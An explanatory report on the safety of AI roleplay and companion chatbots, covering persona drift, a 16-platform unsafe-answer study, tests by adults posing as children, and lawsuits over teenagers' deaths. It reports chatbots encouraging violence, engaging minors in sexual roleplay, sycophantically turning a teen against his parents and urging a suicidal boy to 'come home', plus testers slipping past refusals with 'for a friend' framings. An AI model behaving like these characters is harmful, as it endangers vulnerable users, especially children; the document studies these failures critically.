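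All of these experiments also used general models trained to be helpful assistants. When such a model drifts out of character, it can revert to a fairly cautious assistant persona. In a model that a platform has fine-tuned on villains' dialogue, that persona may be weakened or gone. Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of training reduces refusals even for dignified characters, so a fine-tuned model playing Maren could gradually lose the character over a hundred rounds without becoming much safer.

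Long conversations become dangerous under particular conditions, especially when the user is distressed, delusional or persistent, so the common claim is wrong as a general rule. Dark roleplay can easily meet those conditions, but an hour of casual conversation with a vampire character probably doesn't.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that early instructions lose influence. To choose each word, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives some parts of the earlier text more weight than others. A character definition at the top of the text competes with much more text for that weight in the hundredth round than in the first. Platforms send the definition again with every message, but this doesn't solve the problem if it always goes at the top, because it still gets farther from the latest message.

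*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce persona drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD, and judges rated how strongly the symptoms came across. Repeating the whole persona description during the conversation reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most effective remedy reduced drift by 87%, using another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the target and write a short, specific correction.

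Repeating the description reduced the drift, so the fading of early instructions is probably one cause. But most of the drift remained, which suggests that something else also made the students drift out of character. Fading instructions also can't explain why models drifted in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, because those models had no system prompt.

Models may also imitate their own earlier replies, so that a Maren who has answered three questions about poison is more likely to answer a fourth. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In 100 conversations, Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently depending on what had come before it, and more often when the conversation stayed on one topic. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier replies from multi-turn maths problems partly restored its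 performance.

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of the model behind the character platform Talkie, also describes repetition and formatting glitches as "contagious", because the model copies them from its own earlier replies. This imitation may help a character last. In the interviews by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, nearly every earlier reply was an example of the character talking about themselves, and the characters held up better than in conversations about recipes and travel. They still faded, so imitation wasn't enough to prevent this.

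Imitation does not explain everything that Moore and colleagues found. After they controlled for how much of each behaviour the earlier replies already contained, an extra 100 messages still raised romantic and similar behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and made models about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. They detected no effect on actively helping the user to cause harm.

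Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, which is known as sycophancy. Leins and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more of the user's interaction history could make models more agreeable. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. This shows that conversation can change a model's answers, but not that sycophancy was the cause.

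Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something similar when they had models debate each other for 20 turns. Each model settled into its own habits when it debated a copy of itself. When two different models debated, they influenced each other's styles, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is also a reason to be careful with experiments in which a model plays the user. Some of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, and some of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's tests, could come from two models influencing each other in ways that a person and a model wouldn't.

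Agreement is probably the most important of these three causes for dark roleplay, although the direct evidence for it is the weakest. It would explain why long roleplays can go in such different directions. Maren will tend to become crueller with a user who enjoys her cruelty and remorseful with one who wants to redeem her.

### The cost of staying in character

For a character platform, a character's drift towards the model's default assistant persona is a defect. Users who have spent weeks with a character don't want it to start talking like a customer service agent. MiniMax reports that when a new model changed a familiar character's voice, users complained on social media or switched back to the old version.

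MiniMax therefore built MiniMax-M2-her, a model meant to stay in character over long conversations. To produce its training data, one model played the character and another played the user, and every few turns a third model rewrote the latest part of the story to fix inconsistencies. MiniMax then tested the finished model and its competitors in 100-turn conversations, counting out-of-character replies as errors unless the story gave the character a reason to change. According to MiniMax, most models deteriorated after about 20 turns, while its own stayed stable and came first overall.

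In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the models became safer because they were getting worse at playing their personas, so a company that keeps a dark character from fading may also prevent the gain in safety. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests as itself and 70% as Maren. If Maren gradually fades, the refusal rate might climb from 70% to nearly 95% over a hundred rounds. If the company prevents the fading, the rate may stay at 70%, and the model would then grant 30% of harmful requests at the end of the conversation instead of about 5%.

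Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. MiniMax's test includes an item on balancing safety boundaries with emotional interaction, but its account gives no refusal rates over the 100 turns. Leins and colleagues measured only whether their student personas stayed in character, and a student with ADHD has no particular reason to give out dangerous information. It would be fairly easy to test this by repeating Maren's definition every few rounds and asking the XSTest questions at the same ten points.

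The dilemma may be avoidable. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models stayed in character better over time and had a smaller safety gap between the character and the plain model. Jun and colleagues made villains much more convincing while keeping flagged lines below 1%. A platform could also make caution part of the character. If Maren's definition says that she guards her recipes jealously, a model that stays in character will also keep refusing to share them. The tailored corrections that Leins and colleagues tested might suit this approach, since a monitor could detect when Maren was revealing too much and remind the model of her pride.

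### Weeks with real users

No published study appears to have followed real users' conversations with a dark character over weeks. The closest is *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed conversations between 110 people and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Each participant talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it remembered earlier sessions.

When users expressed inner distress, the share of the chatbot's replies that were follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The share that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by nearly 4 points a week, though hardly any of that increase was pushback. The mix of distress and other subjects that users raised didn't measurably change over the four weeks. In this case, the chatbot became more cautious and asked fewer questions as the relationship went on, contrary to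 the common claim that safety collapses. That change may still be bad for someone who needs to talk.

GPT-4.1 wasn't playing a character, though. Chu and colleagues also had conversations donated by Character.AI users, but couldn't follow those users over time. They removed roleplay that had no connection with the user's real identity, which probably excluded most of the villains. The transcripts also didn't include the character definitions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a cruel reply came from drift or from the creator's instructions.

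Lawsuits have made some real long conversations public, but lawyers selected them because something had gone terribly wrong. A proper study would need a platform's own records, including character definitions, discarded replies and dates, for users who came to harm and for the many who presumably didn't.

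## How deployed platforms answer harmful requests

Unlike laboratory researchers, who choose the model, character and training data, outsiders studying platforms such as JanitorAI or Talkie must test whatever combination of model, instructions and filters the company is running. They can only find out how it behaves by talking to the characters. One academic team put single questions to thousands of characters. Campaign groups have mostly posed as children and observed how the conversations developed.

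### 160,000 questions

Wei and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests. On each of 16 platforms, they picked 100 popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing. They used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public test that combines several older ones and has 16 categories, including toxic content, defamation, fraud and illegal activities. They divided the questions at random among the characters in each group, 50 per character, so each group answered the full set. This made 10,000 questions per platform, which took about a week to ask, and 160,000 in all.

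The researchers asked each question in a new chat, so no earlier conversation could affect the answer. A language model called MD-Judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counted as unsafe. If a platform permitted a character to produce adult content, the researchers didn't penalize unsafe answers to the questions about adult content.

The 16 platforms had an average unsafe response rate of 65.1%, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models that answered the same questions. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%, and LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third-lowest. Even LoveScape's rate was well above those of the general-purpose models, which all stayed below 25%.

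### Safe answers without refusals

The platforms' characters refused less than 12% of harmful requests, according to the slides that Wei and colleagues presented with their paper. JanitorAI was an exception at 28%. Microsoft's Phi-4, the most cautious general model, refused 40%. The researchers suspect that most platforms have no real mechanism for refusing, perhaps because refusals put users off.

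This probably explains some of the unsafe answers, but the refusal and safety rankings don't match very well. LoveScape and Character.AI were among the safest platforms and had two of the three lowest refusal rates. JanitorAI refused the most but ranked only seventh for safety. Two of Meta's Llama models also refused less than 10% of the time while giving fairly few unsafe answers. A model can stay safe without refusing by correcting a false claim or offering harmless advice, and a character can ignore the question and respond only with a gesture, such as a smirk.

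The refusal count is also approximate. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "as an AI" and "unethical", and added any replies that the platform had blocked. This search would miss Maren's line about not taking pupils who hang, but could count a line in which she says "I'm sorry" to the duke for spilling his wine.

### Results by subject

The platforms did worst on security threats, persuasion and manipulation, and illegal activities, where the typical platform gave unsafe answers to about 80% of questions. They did better on privacy, where the figure was under 60%. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers 46% of the time when the researchers asked about it.

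The platforms differed most from general models on unfair representation (stereotypes and prejudice) and false beliefs. General models scored close to zero on both, while the typical platform scored around 60%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training for roleplay may have undone safety work that had been very successful in these areas.

Some of these answers may just be good characterisation. A medieval poisoner should believe that bad air causes disease, and a model that plays her well will say so. Most adults would understand this as part of the story. The same mistake is more worrying from a character presented as a doctor or therapist, because a user may act on it.

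### Which characters were less safe

Because the platforms differed so much, the researchers subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores. A character that gave unsafe answers 75% of the time on a platform averaging 65% scored 0.10. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the characters from their public descriptions, and agreed with its labels for 96 of the 100 characters they checked.

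| Type of character | Difference from platform average |
|---|---|
| Villains, members of criminal groups, sex workers, adult content creators | More than +0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt personality | About +0.13 |
| Enemy of the user | +0.082 |
| Lover or paramour | +0.072 |
| Dislikes the user | +0.05 |
| Victim of harm or loss | −0.03 |
| Friend of the user | −0.042 |
| Child | −0.097 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic personality | About −0.10 |

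This fits the laboratory finding that training a model to play villains weakens its refusals more than training it to play decent people. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would be wrong for a villain who is also cruel and hates the user.

Villainy explains only part of the problem. On a platform where 65% of answers are unsafe on average, a humble character would still give unsafe answers about 55% of the time, three times the rate for general models. The unsafe rate differs by about 23 percentage points between cruel and humble characters and by 41 points between the best and worst platforms, so someone who wanted safer answers would probably gain more by changing platforms than by avoiding villains.

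Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight and was at most 10 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing, which could be a commercial problem. But Kieserman and colleagues found that violent stories are popular on Character.AI, so users may choose these characters for their stories rather than for the less cautious answers that come with them.

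### One villain's score

Suppose Maren is on a platform with an average unsafe response rate of 0.65. An average character there would give 32 or 33 unsafe answers to 50 questions. If Maren is 0.15 above average, like a typical villain, her true rate is 0.80 and she should give about 40.

Fifty questions aren't many, so her measured score could differ quite a lot from her true rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

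√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of questions. For Maren it is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057. Her score would fall within two standard errors of 0.80 about 95% of the time, which means anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. An average character would usually score between 0.52 and 0.78, so the two ranges overlap.

An average character has a 1.6% chance of giving 40 or more unsafe answers, so if all 200 characters tested on a platform were average, about three would still do so by chance. It would be unfair to call a particular character dangerous on this evidence alone.

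Group averages are much more reliable. The researchers analysed only groups that made up at least 1% of their sample, or 32 characters. Together, 32 characters would have answered 1,600 questions, so with a true rate of 0.80, the standard error from the questions falls to 0.01. Differences among villains add some uncertainty, but a difference of more than 0.15 is too large to be due to chance in which questions they got.

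### The classifier

Wei and colleagues also tried to predict which characters would be unsafe without asking them anything. They counted a character as "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean and "safer" if it was below the mean, and left out those in between. They then trained six types of classifier (programs that sort items into groups) on 80% of the remaining characters and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers used each character's labelled traits, popularity and adult-content setting.

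The best one had an F1-score of 0.81. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged characters that really were unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe characters that the program flagged:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

For example, if the test included 100 unsafe characters, the program might flag 81 of them, miss the other 19 and wrongly flag 19 safe characters. Its precision, recall and F1 would then all be 0.81.

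A platform would probably get worse results in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of characters fall in the gap that the researchers left out, and a platform would have to label those too. The researchers excluded them because either label would be acceptable, and counting both as correct would inflate the result. That is a fair reason, but borderline characters are also the hardest to sort. Some labels will also be wrong because each depends on only 50 answers.

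The classifier was worse at predicting what kind of unsafe answer a character would give. The best F1-score was 0.75 for security threats but only 0.59 for adult content and 0.56 for defamation. Being overweight was among the most useful traits for predicting overall safety, presumably because of the sorts of characters that creators make overweight. A platform that used the classifier for warnings or search filters might therefore penalise harmless characters for their looks. The platform could probably build a better classifier, since it has the full character definitions.

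### How far to trust the 65.1%

MD-Judge seems accurate enough for averages. The researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen answers by hand and compared their labels with MD-Judge's. Their published accuracy figures imply that MD-Judge flagged 286 answers as unsafe, while they flagged 276. It made 42 false alarms and missed 32 unsafe answers, so the errors nearly cancelled out. That may not hold for the general models. MD-Judge wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe answers in this sample, and a similar error rate on the general models' answers could account for their entire 17.7% unsafe rate. The true gap might then be wider than the published one.

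The test questions were harder than those most people ask. Wei and colleagues used all of SALAD-Bench's "attack-enhanced" questions, which they chose because they are more challenging. They also asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, so a character had two chances to give an unsafe answer. The 65.1% rate therefore applies to difficult questions about harmful subjects, and the rate across everything people discuss with characters must be far lower.

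In other ways the test was mild. The researchers didn't build up a story first, ask for a new version of a refused answer or edit the character's lines, so a persistent user could probably get more out of Maren than their test would have.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with general models is that those models answered as themselves. The gap between 17.7% and 65.1% therefore combines the effects of playing a character, the platform's fine-tuning and weak filters. The researchers could have separated the effect of roleplay from the other two by giving GPT-4o and the other general models the same character descriptions. If GPT-4o had reached 50% when playing a villain, roleplay would explain most of the gap, whereas if it had stayed at 20%, the difference would be mostly due to the platforms.

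The comparison models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also date from 2024 and 2025. Their developers have since released much stronger models, and platforms change their models too, so both averages describe the products of that period.

### Insults and instructions

A single "unsafe" label can cover very different answers. Suppose a user asks Maren how to read a neighbour's private messages. She might just call him a maggot. She might advise him to bribe the neighbour's maid and steam the letters open. Or the model might break character and explain a method that works on a modern phone. MD-Judge could reasonably flag all three, the first as toxic and the others as help with breaking the law, but only the third would be much use to a stalker.

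In the study, MD-Judge also assigned every unsafe answer to a category, which sometimes differed from the category of the question. Toxic answers to questions about something else made up 7.7% of unsafe answers on character platforms, compared with 3.2% among general models. Stray insults were therefore more common on the platforms, but they can't explain most of the unsafe answers. The rates of unsafe answers were highest for questions about security threats and illegal activities, where an unsafe answer usually means giving the help requested.

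That still doesn't show how much of the help was usable. MD-Judge didn't check whether instructions would work, and a fluent answer can be wrong or belong entirely to the story. Wei and colleagues have published all the questions and answers, so somebody could count how many answers would help a real person do harm. That count would be much more informative than 65.1% about the risk that the poisoner illustrates.

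Wei and colleagues don't think every unsafe answer is a mistake. Their slides give the example of a user who tells Asuka, a hot-tempered anime heroine, that they feel suicidal. If the model gives a standard refusal, it stops being Asuka. If a filter blocks the conversation, the confused user cancels their subscription. With no safeguards, Asuka insults the user and encourages suicide, which the researchers describe as very like her but sometimes very dangerous. They conclude that platforms should document each character's safety and let users choose the level of safety they want.

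This is sensible for insults, but the example is a poor argument for it. Someone who chose an abrasive character on a good day may badly need a different one on a terrible day, and is unlikely to change a setting first. The slides also leave out the obvious option of having Asuka call the user an idiot for thinking that nobody would miss them, and then demand that they ring someone right now. The researchers draw a better line in their paper, where they say that users might expect a criminal character to be toxic, but that it is worrying when the character also gives advice on committing real crimes.

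### Fifty hours as a child

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested how characters treat a child over the course of a conversation, which single questions can't show. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Emma, for instance, was a lonely 13-year-old *Star Wars* fan with autism and depression. Olivia was 12, so her account listed her as 13, the platform's minimum age, but she told every character her real age.

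The researchers picked ten characters likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24 characters that mostly gave perfunctory or repetitive replies, and went back to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes. They recorded 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours altogether.

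| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Few of the characters in the published examples were villains. A 34-year-old art teacher told Olivia he had romantic feelings for her. Rey, the heroine of recent *Star Wars* films, helped Emma hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, told her that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to make fun of her. Restricting only dark characters would have left children free to talk to all three.

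The filters blocked explicit text but not the conversation leading up to it. When they blocked a sexual message from a character who was a 21-year-old beach artist, the character urged Olivia to move to a "private chat", though the conversation was already private. In another chat, a therapist character asked Emma how old she was, and the platform stopped her from typing "13".

The total of 669 can't be turned into an unsafe response rate without knowing how many replies the characters sent. The rate would be 22% if they replied once a minute and 11% if they replied twice a minute. The researchers counted each harmful reply separately, so one long kissing scene could add dozens to the total. They also kept only the more responsive characters for the long chats, so they spent more time with those most likely to go along with whatever a child suggested.

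They sometimes steered the conversation, too. Olivia offered to change schools so that she and the teacher could be together. Amir, who was 14, suggested sneaking his phone into school, and a *Spider-Man* character gave him tips on hiding it. In other chats, the character introduced the bad idea. When Emma asked the pirate swordsman Zoro how they would live after running away, he suggested odd jobs, then picking pockets, then robbing people with blades. He also proposed a fake kidnapping to mislead her parents.

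The results still have some value despite the steering, because real 14-year-olds often suggest stupid things, and an adult in the teacher's position would have to say no whoever started it. But because of the steering, the test can't show how often a child who never pushed would end up in a conversation like these. A count of which side first raised each harmful subject would have helped, and other people can still make one because ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts.

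The groups tested Character.AI after it had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025, two months after they published their findings, the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s. The findings now matter mainly for children who give a false age and for platforms that have not made the same change.

### Planning an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies and campaigns against online harm, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots, most of them general-purpose assistants. They ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who seemed to be planning attacks such as school shootings,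 assassinations and synagogue bombings. On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases.

ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude did best, discouraging violence in 76% of its responses. It refused 49 of 72 requests, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Gizmodo questioned the study's statistical rigour, and 72 responses is a small sample, but the difference between Claude and Perplexity is too large to be due to chance.

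General-purpose models did far worse here than in the study by Wei and colleagues, probably because the requests were different. Kaun (2026), presenting CCDH's research, reports that chatbots gave out information such as maps of schools and places to buy weapons. A school map is harmless unless the user has said he wants to shoot his classmates. To refuse, a model has to connect an ordinary request with what the user said earlier. A test that opens a new chat for every question can't measure this ability.

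Character.AI failed in a different way, by encouraging violence in seven cases. Engadget reports that it told a tester to "use a gun" on a health insurance executive. It also gave the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the tester was "planning a little raid". CCDH called the platform "uniquely unsafe". A would-be attacker can easily find a party's address, so the encouragement was probably more dangerous than the address.

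However, Gizmodo notes that the testers based that verdict on a single anime character, and Wei and colleagues found that characters on the same platform differ significantly in safety. Another of Character.AI's millions of characters might have reacted with horror or given a more harmful reply. Gizmodo also reports that a filter notice appeared only after the reply, when the user could already have read the reply.

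CNN sent its findings to all ten companies. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, according to Engadget. A Character.AI spokesperson pointed to the platform's "prominent disclaimers" that conversations are fictional, Mashable reported. A disclaimer may help a user upset by a villain's threats, but it doesn't prevent someone from using a real address that a chatbot provides.

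### Comparing the scores

These tests would count the same reply differently. The entries below follow from each test's methods, and the researchers might disagree about individual cases.

| Reply | Wei and colleagues | ParentsTogether Action | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vicious insult | Unsafe | Harmful if aimed at a child | Not help with an attack |
| "Do it", with no practical detail | Unsafe | Harmful | Encouragement |
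| Where to buy a weapon nearby | Unsafe if the question is plainly harmful | Harmful | Help with an attack |
| A teacher's declaration of love to a 12-year-old | Unlikely to come up | Harmful | Unlikely to come up |

CCDH's measure of assistance comes closest to measuring usable harmful information, while ParentsTogether mostly counted harm to the user from the conversation itself. If Character.AI had removed every insult from its characters' replies, Wei and colleagues would probably have found fewer unsafe answers, but the art teacher would have shown the same interest in Olivia.

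### Ratings and retests

In April 2025 Common Sense Media rated AI companions "Unacceptable" for minors. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* says that testers easily got around age limits and Character.AI's special protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, told Fortune (2025) that the systems readily produced sexual misconduct, stereotypes and advice that could kill someone who followed it. The group gave ChatGPT a milder rating of "moderate risk". PBS reports that it considered ChatGPT's protections good enough to make it safer than chatbots built to play realistic characters or romantic partners.

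The ratings match Wei and colleagues' findings about which kind of product is riskier, but they are judgements rather than measurements. They combine safety with considerations such as fairness and trustworthiness, so a parent can't tell from a rating how often a product goes wrong. The two product categories can also overlap. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the US Senate on the organisation's behalf that ChatGPT counts as a companion when people use it for emotional support. If a lonely teenager uses ChatGPT this way, it could be a moderate risk under one category and unacceptable under the other.

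Nobody appears to have repeated any of these tests on the same character platforms. The closest equivalent is CCDH's repeated testing of ChatGPT. In 2025 its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds struggling with suicidal thoughts, body image, or alcohol and drugs. Kaun reports that 43% of the replies to prompts on such subjects were harmful. The researchers easily got past refusals by saying that the information was for a friend or a school presentation. Much like a fictional framing, these excuses give the model a harmless reason to answer.

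OpenAI then released GPT-5, which used safe completion instead of flat refusals. When CCDH tried the same kinds of prompt on it, the harmful share rose 10 points to 53%, and the share of replies that invited the user to continue rose from 9% to 99%. This suggests that safe completion, which works well for villains in fiction, may be a worse fit for a distressed 13-year-old. However, the rise in the harmful share doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers were in more danger, because partial answers may be more likely than refusals to contain something that a strict judge considers harmful. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety service, notes that CCDH plans to test GPT-6.

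A newer test focuses on encouragement, which set Character.AI apart in CCDH's results. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes the Elevate benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against violent extremism. The foundation tested 11 chatbots to see whether their replies could push a user with a grievance towards violence.

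## Deaths and injuries linked to character chats

Several American families have blamed Character.AI for a child's death, suicide attempts, self-harm or violence. Most of the details come from their complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit and set out what one side hopes to prove. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) records that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports from the court files that the main cases ended that October without a trial, so no judge or jury has decided whether the families' accounts are right.

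### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, describes his decline in her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). Within about two months of starting, he had become withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. He slept so little that the school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him for falling asleep in class. He spent his snack money on a $9.99 monthly subscription. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices, and once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new account.

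He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and called himself Aegon or Daenero. In the chats, she was in love with him. Garcia doesn't say how much he chatted each day, but he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a single day without the character. A therapist saw him five times in late 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended that he spend less time on social media. The therapist didn't know that he used Character.AI.

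On 23 February 2024, the teenager's parents took his phone after trouble at school and told him he would get it back in May. He found it five days later and opened his chat with the Daenerys chatbot, which asked him to "come home" to her. According to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, he asked what would happen if he came right now, the chatbot encouraged him, and he died moments later.

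Character.AI argued in court that free speech protected the chats. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports that around October 2024, when Garcia sued, the company first added a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a national helpline. Google, which Garcia also sued, has said it played no part in developing the product.

### Juliana Peralta

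Juliana Peralta, an honour-roll student in Colorado, was 13 when she downloaded the app in August 2023. She died by suicide that November, after less than three months of chatting with Hero, a friendly character based on one in the video game *Omori*. The Washington Post saw 300 pages of her chats, so the evidence isn't limited to excerpts her family's lawyers chose.

Juliana was already feeling isolated when she started confiding in a chatbot called Hero. When she wrote that her friends left her out, Hero replied that it never would. It suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and when her mother booked an appointment with a therapist, it advised Juliana to go. When she wrote that she was going to write a suicide letter, the chatbot replied with a plea to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." She died about a week before the appointment. Her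 parents didn't learn until 2025 that she had told the chatbot she was suicidal.

Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News that she presumed Juliana had sent messages like this every day and got pep talks in return. Juliana's parents also allege that characters started sexual conversations with her. Before they sued, a Character.AI spokesperson declined to comment on potential litigation and said that the company took its users' safety very seriously. Character.AI added the helpline pop-up about 11 months after Juliana's death.

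### Families in Texas and New York

Two Texas families sued together in December 2024, using initials for their children. J.F., an autistic boy, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 15, and his mother discovered it about seven months later. His parents had forbidden social media, limited his free screen time to two hours a day and blocked apps Apple rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+ until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them.

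In the *Complaint for Strict Liability* (2024), J.F.'s family describe a gentle boy who had been happy learning at home. They say that after he started using the app, he almost stopped talking, had panic attacks and began to harm himself. He pushed his mother when she took his phone in September 2023, and punched, kicked and bit her when she took it again in October. In September 2025, his mother told a US Senate hearing that he was in a residential treatment facility (Fortune, 2025). Character.AI afterwards said of all the families who had spoken that it was "saddened by their losses".

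The other Texas child, B.R., was nine when an older child at a youth group showed her the app. She used it for almost two years, and her mother alleges that sexualised chats caused her to develop sexualised behaviour too early. This allegation is hard to assess because the family's lawyers don't name any of the characters she talked to or quote any of her chats.

The Washington Post also describes a 14-year-old in New York, called "Nina" in her family's complaint. The family alleges that chatbots based on familiar characters, including some from *Harry Potter*, turned her against her mother. When her mother cut off her access, Nina attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. In a letter before the attempt, she wrote that "those ai bots made me feel loved".

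### Affectionate and hostile characters

Most of the characters in these cases were affectionate.

| User | Character | How the character treated the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell, 14 | Daenerys Targaryen | As a lover |
| Juliana, 13 | Hero | As a loyal friend |
| Nina, 14 | Characters from *Harry Potter* and elsewhere | Sympathetic to her, hostile to her mother |
| J.F., 15 when he began | "Shonie" | Adoring |
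| | "Bully Xiao" | Hostile |
| B.R., 9 when she began | Unnamed | Sexual |
| Users in Kentucky's complaint, some of them children | Unidentified | Insulting, or encouraging self-harm |

Of the characters linked to the two deaths, only Daenerys could count as dark. The ABA Journal describes her as a heroine who later becomes the villain, but in Sewell's chats the chatbot played her as a devoted girlfriend.

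J.F. talked to both affectionate and hostile characters. Shonie, who said she adored him, allegedly introduced the subject of self-harm. She told him she had hurt herself when she was sad, and presented this as a secret that might make him stop loving her. Bully Xiao sneered at him for thinking self-harm would get him attention. J.F.'s lawyers list Xiao's reply among the few they found that acknowledged how serious the problem was. Another came from a character who made J.F. promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline.

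Few of the gravest cases involve villainous characters. This may be because people are more likely to trust someone who loves them than a bully, whose words they usually discount, at least when they have other people to listen to. A dangerous idea may also seem less alarming when a loved one confides it. A simpler explanation is that lonely teenagers may mostly choose affectionate characters. If so, most of the teenagers who come to harm will have been talking to affectionate characters, even if cruel ones are more dangerous per hour of use.

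### Romance and sexual roleplay

Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual roleplay with Sewell over weeks or months, although he had mentioned his age in the chats. Tech Justice Law, which helped represent his parents, adds that a character urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding "other women". An adult might enjoy this as a cliché of jealous romance, but it gave a 14-year-old who took it seriously a reason to keep away from girls at school.

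In J.F.'s case, a character playing his sister made a sexual advance and continued after he clearly objected. A model may have no information about a user's age, but J.F.'s objection was in the conversation it was responding to.

The sexual chats would be a serious wrong even if they played no part in any suicide, and it is much easier to show that they happened than that they led to a death. They may have contributed indirectly to Sewell's death by deepening his attachment to the chatbot. His journal suggests this, since he listed sex, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for.

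### Complaints about parents

The most detailed evidence of isolation from family concerns J.F., who often complained to characters about his parents. His mother once encouraged him to draw and offered to buy him an electric pencil sharpener, but forgot it at the shop. J.F. told a character called Astolfo, which replied that it was as if his parents were trying to "kill your hobbies", and that this would fit their pattern of neglect.

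The characters often took a complaint further than J.F. had. When he called his parents overprotective "to a degree", one character replied that they were far too protective and wouldn't let him grow up. A psychologist character suggested that they had almost stolen his childhood. A spaceman from the video game *Among Us* called them "weird and controlling", and a character based on the singer Billie Eilish taunted him for not doing something about his parents.

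One company's technology produced all of these characters' replies, and the replies were based only on J.F.'s side of the story. To him, they may have looked like several people independently reaching the same conclusion. Someone who asks five friends about a quarrel with his mother will probably find one who thinks she has a point.

The lawyers argue that such replies came from the product's design and weren't a natural result of J.F.'s conversations. But most of the chats they describe begin with J.F.'s own grievances, which suggests that the characters were agreeing with him too readily rather than setting out to alienate him. The lawyers also blame the characters' sycophancy. Either way, the effect on J.F. may have been much the same. When he told one character that he planned to show his parents his injuries so that they could help him, it replied that they didn't sound like people who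 would care, and he wrote back, "You're right."

This is probably the most damaging reply in the Texas case, because the user had been about to ask for help. Hero, by contrast, told Juliana to keep her appointment, so affectionate characters don't always drive users away from other people. But her parents allege that it also kept encouraging her to return to the app, and a child can follow both pieces of advice while still telling only the chatbot how bad things are.

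### In-character replies to suicidal messages

A character can object to suicide and still handle it badly. The Christian Post quotes a chat in which Sewell wrote about wanting to be free from the world and from himself. The Daenerys character told him not to talk like that and said, "I would die if I lost you." He answered that perhaps they could die together. Her line works well as dialogue for a frightened lover in a drama, but the only reason it gives him to live is their relationship, and he quickly suggested a way to die without losing it.

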